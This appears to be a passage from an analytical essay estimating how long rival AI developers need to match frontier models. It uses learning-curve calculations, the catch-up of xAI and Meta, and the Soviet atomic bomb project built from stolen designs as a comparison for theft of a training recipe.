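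xAI is the best-known recent entrant. Elon Musk incorporated it in March 2023 and announced it that July, with a founding team that included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On 9 July 2025 it released Grok 4, which scores 147.4 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3, released twelve weeks earlier, scores 147.3. xAI thus took 24 months from its announcement, or 28 from its incorporation, to produce a model level with a recent one from a leader. By a looser standard it took only 19, because in February 2025 its smaller Grok-3 mini came within half a point of OpenAI's o3-mini.

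These times include raising money, hiring and building a cluster. They are close to the 26 to 31 months the parity calculation gives, on curves of 90% and 80%, for a rival that gains nothing from the recipe. The agreement is probably accidental, because the rival in that calculation needs seven runs to match the leader, whereas xAI caught up after only a few large ones. Its researchers presumably brought experience and learned from published work.

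xAI also seems to have paid for its speed with computing power. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-5, released a month later with a slightly higher score, at 6.6 × 10²⁵. If they are roughly right, xAI used more than seven times as much. A recipe might have saved it a good part of that, and perhaps some months of experiments as well. The 24 months are therefore a loose limit for a rich novice that can recruit experienced people. They don't apply to a government project that can't recruit them.

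Meta falls between a novice and an established follower. It had trained large models for years, but after a disappointing release it hired heavily from competitors in mid-2025. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scores 155.1 on the index, about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old and scores 155.3. Meta rebuilt its team and reached the frontier in less than a year, with hired experts and an enormous budget but, as far as anyone knows, no stolen recipe.

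### Parameters that fit a four-month lag

The delay formula can also run backwards, from an observed lag to the learning curve that would produce it. If inexperience accounts for d days of the lag and the rival's position on the leader's curve is E, then

b × ln(N/E) = ln(1 + d/T(N))

If a leader's eighth run takes 100 days and a four-month lag is due entirely to inexperience, d is about 122 days. A rival on its first run with no help from a recipe has E = 1, so b is 0.796/2.079, or 0.383, which is a progress ratio of 77%. The table gives the ratio for other rivals and for smaller values of d, including 22 days, which is what remains of four months after a 100-day run.

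| Days of lag due to inexperience | First run, no recipe | First run, s = 0.3 | Fifth run, no recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 77% | 56% | 31% |
| 61 | 85% | 71% | 50% |
| 22 | 94% | 87% | 75% |

Learning curves of 80% to 95% seemed defensible for the work that staff can shorten. For a novice, a four-month lag is consistent with that range if inexperience causes half of the lag or less. But the companies that actually trail by four months are not novices. The last column is the closest to their situation, and every ratio in it is steeper than the range allows. A rival on its fifth run needs only 16 days more than a leader on its eighth on an 80% curve, and only 7 days more on a 90% curve. That leaves more than 100 days of the lag to other causes, such as different methods, fewer chips and the timing of releases.

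Even if inexperience alone caused a lag, the lag would not determine the slope, because the equation contains both b and E. For example, a 22-day delay fits an 80% curve with a transferred share of 0.48 as well as it fits a 90% curve with a share of 0.17.

The calendar lag is easier to reconcile with the model. On the 80% curve, if both work without a pause, a rival that has completed one run fewer than the leader reaches each speed 104 days later, or nearly three and a half months, although each of its runs is only about 4% slower. A follower that lags by four months therefore appears to be slightly more than one run behind, and one that lags by eight to ten months appears to be two or three runs behind. Such a follower already trains almost as fast as the leader, so a stolen recipe would help it mainly by letting it skip some of the research between runs.

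### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet bomb project is probably the best-documented case of a rival building from a stolen technical design, and it took more than four years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how two spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed description in June 1945, a month before the first American test. The Soviet Union tested a copy on 29 August 1949.

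The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. On that estimate, espionage cut the lag from six or seven years to four, a saving of a third or slightly more. This agrees with the limiting argument, since the lag was shorter with the stolen design than without it, but it also shows that a stolen recipe can leave most of a lag in place. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes Holloway's figure as apparently a subjective guess, though his study is the most thorough in English.

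Much of the remaining time went into materials. The Western Allies had bought up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium in a reactor, but separating enough uranium-235 for the simpler type of bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Holloway's estimate does not divide the four years between materials and know-how, and the reactor dates give only a rough idea of the split. The first Soviet experimental reactor started up in December 1946, and the first reactor for making bomb plutonium started up in June 1948. By then three of the four years had passed and the project still had to make and purify the plutonium, so the bomb's design is very unlikely to have caused most of the wait.

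Materials account for only part of the three years, because the engineers also had to learn how to build and run the reactors. Spies helped with this too, by supplying plant designs and reports on how to produce the material for a bomb. They passed on about 10,000 pages in all. The United States published an official account, the Smyth Report, in August 1945, and Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve. Holloway attributes the project's good use of the intelligence to strong Soviet schools of physics and radiochemistry. The delay calculations likewise assume competent engineers.

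Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the stolen designs saved any time. Soviet scientists checked them repeatedly, partly because they could have been American disinformation and partly because the project's leaders expected to be executed if the first test failed. Gordin concedes that the designs removed a great deal of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design should normally be easier than inventing one. That seems right, but checking still takes time that a learning curve does not include.

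An AI developer could check a stolen recipe much faster. It can train small versions of the model in a few days and compare the results with the leader's logs, if it has those too, whereas the Soviet project couldn't test a small bomb. A rival that already has comparable chips has also solved the equivalent of the uranium problem. Both differences suggest a much shorter delay than four years. The Soviet case is a closer match for a rival that still has to obtain its chips, and getting them could easily take longer than the delay from inexperience.
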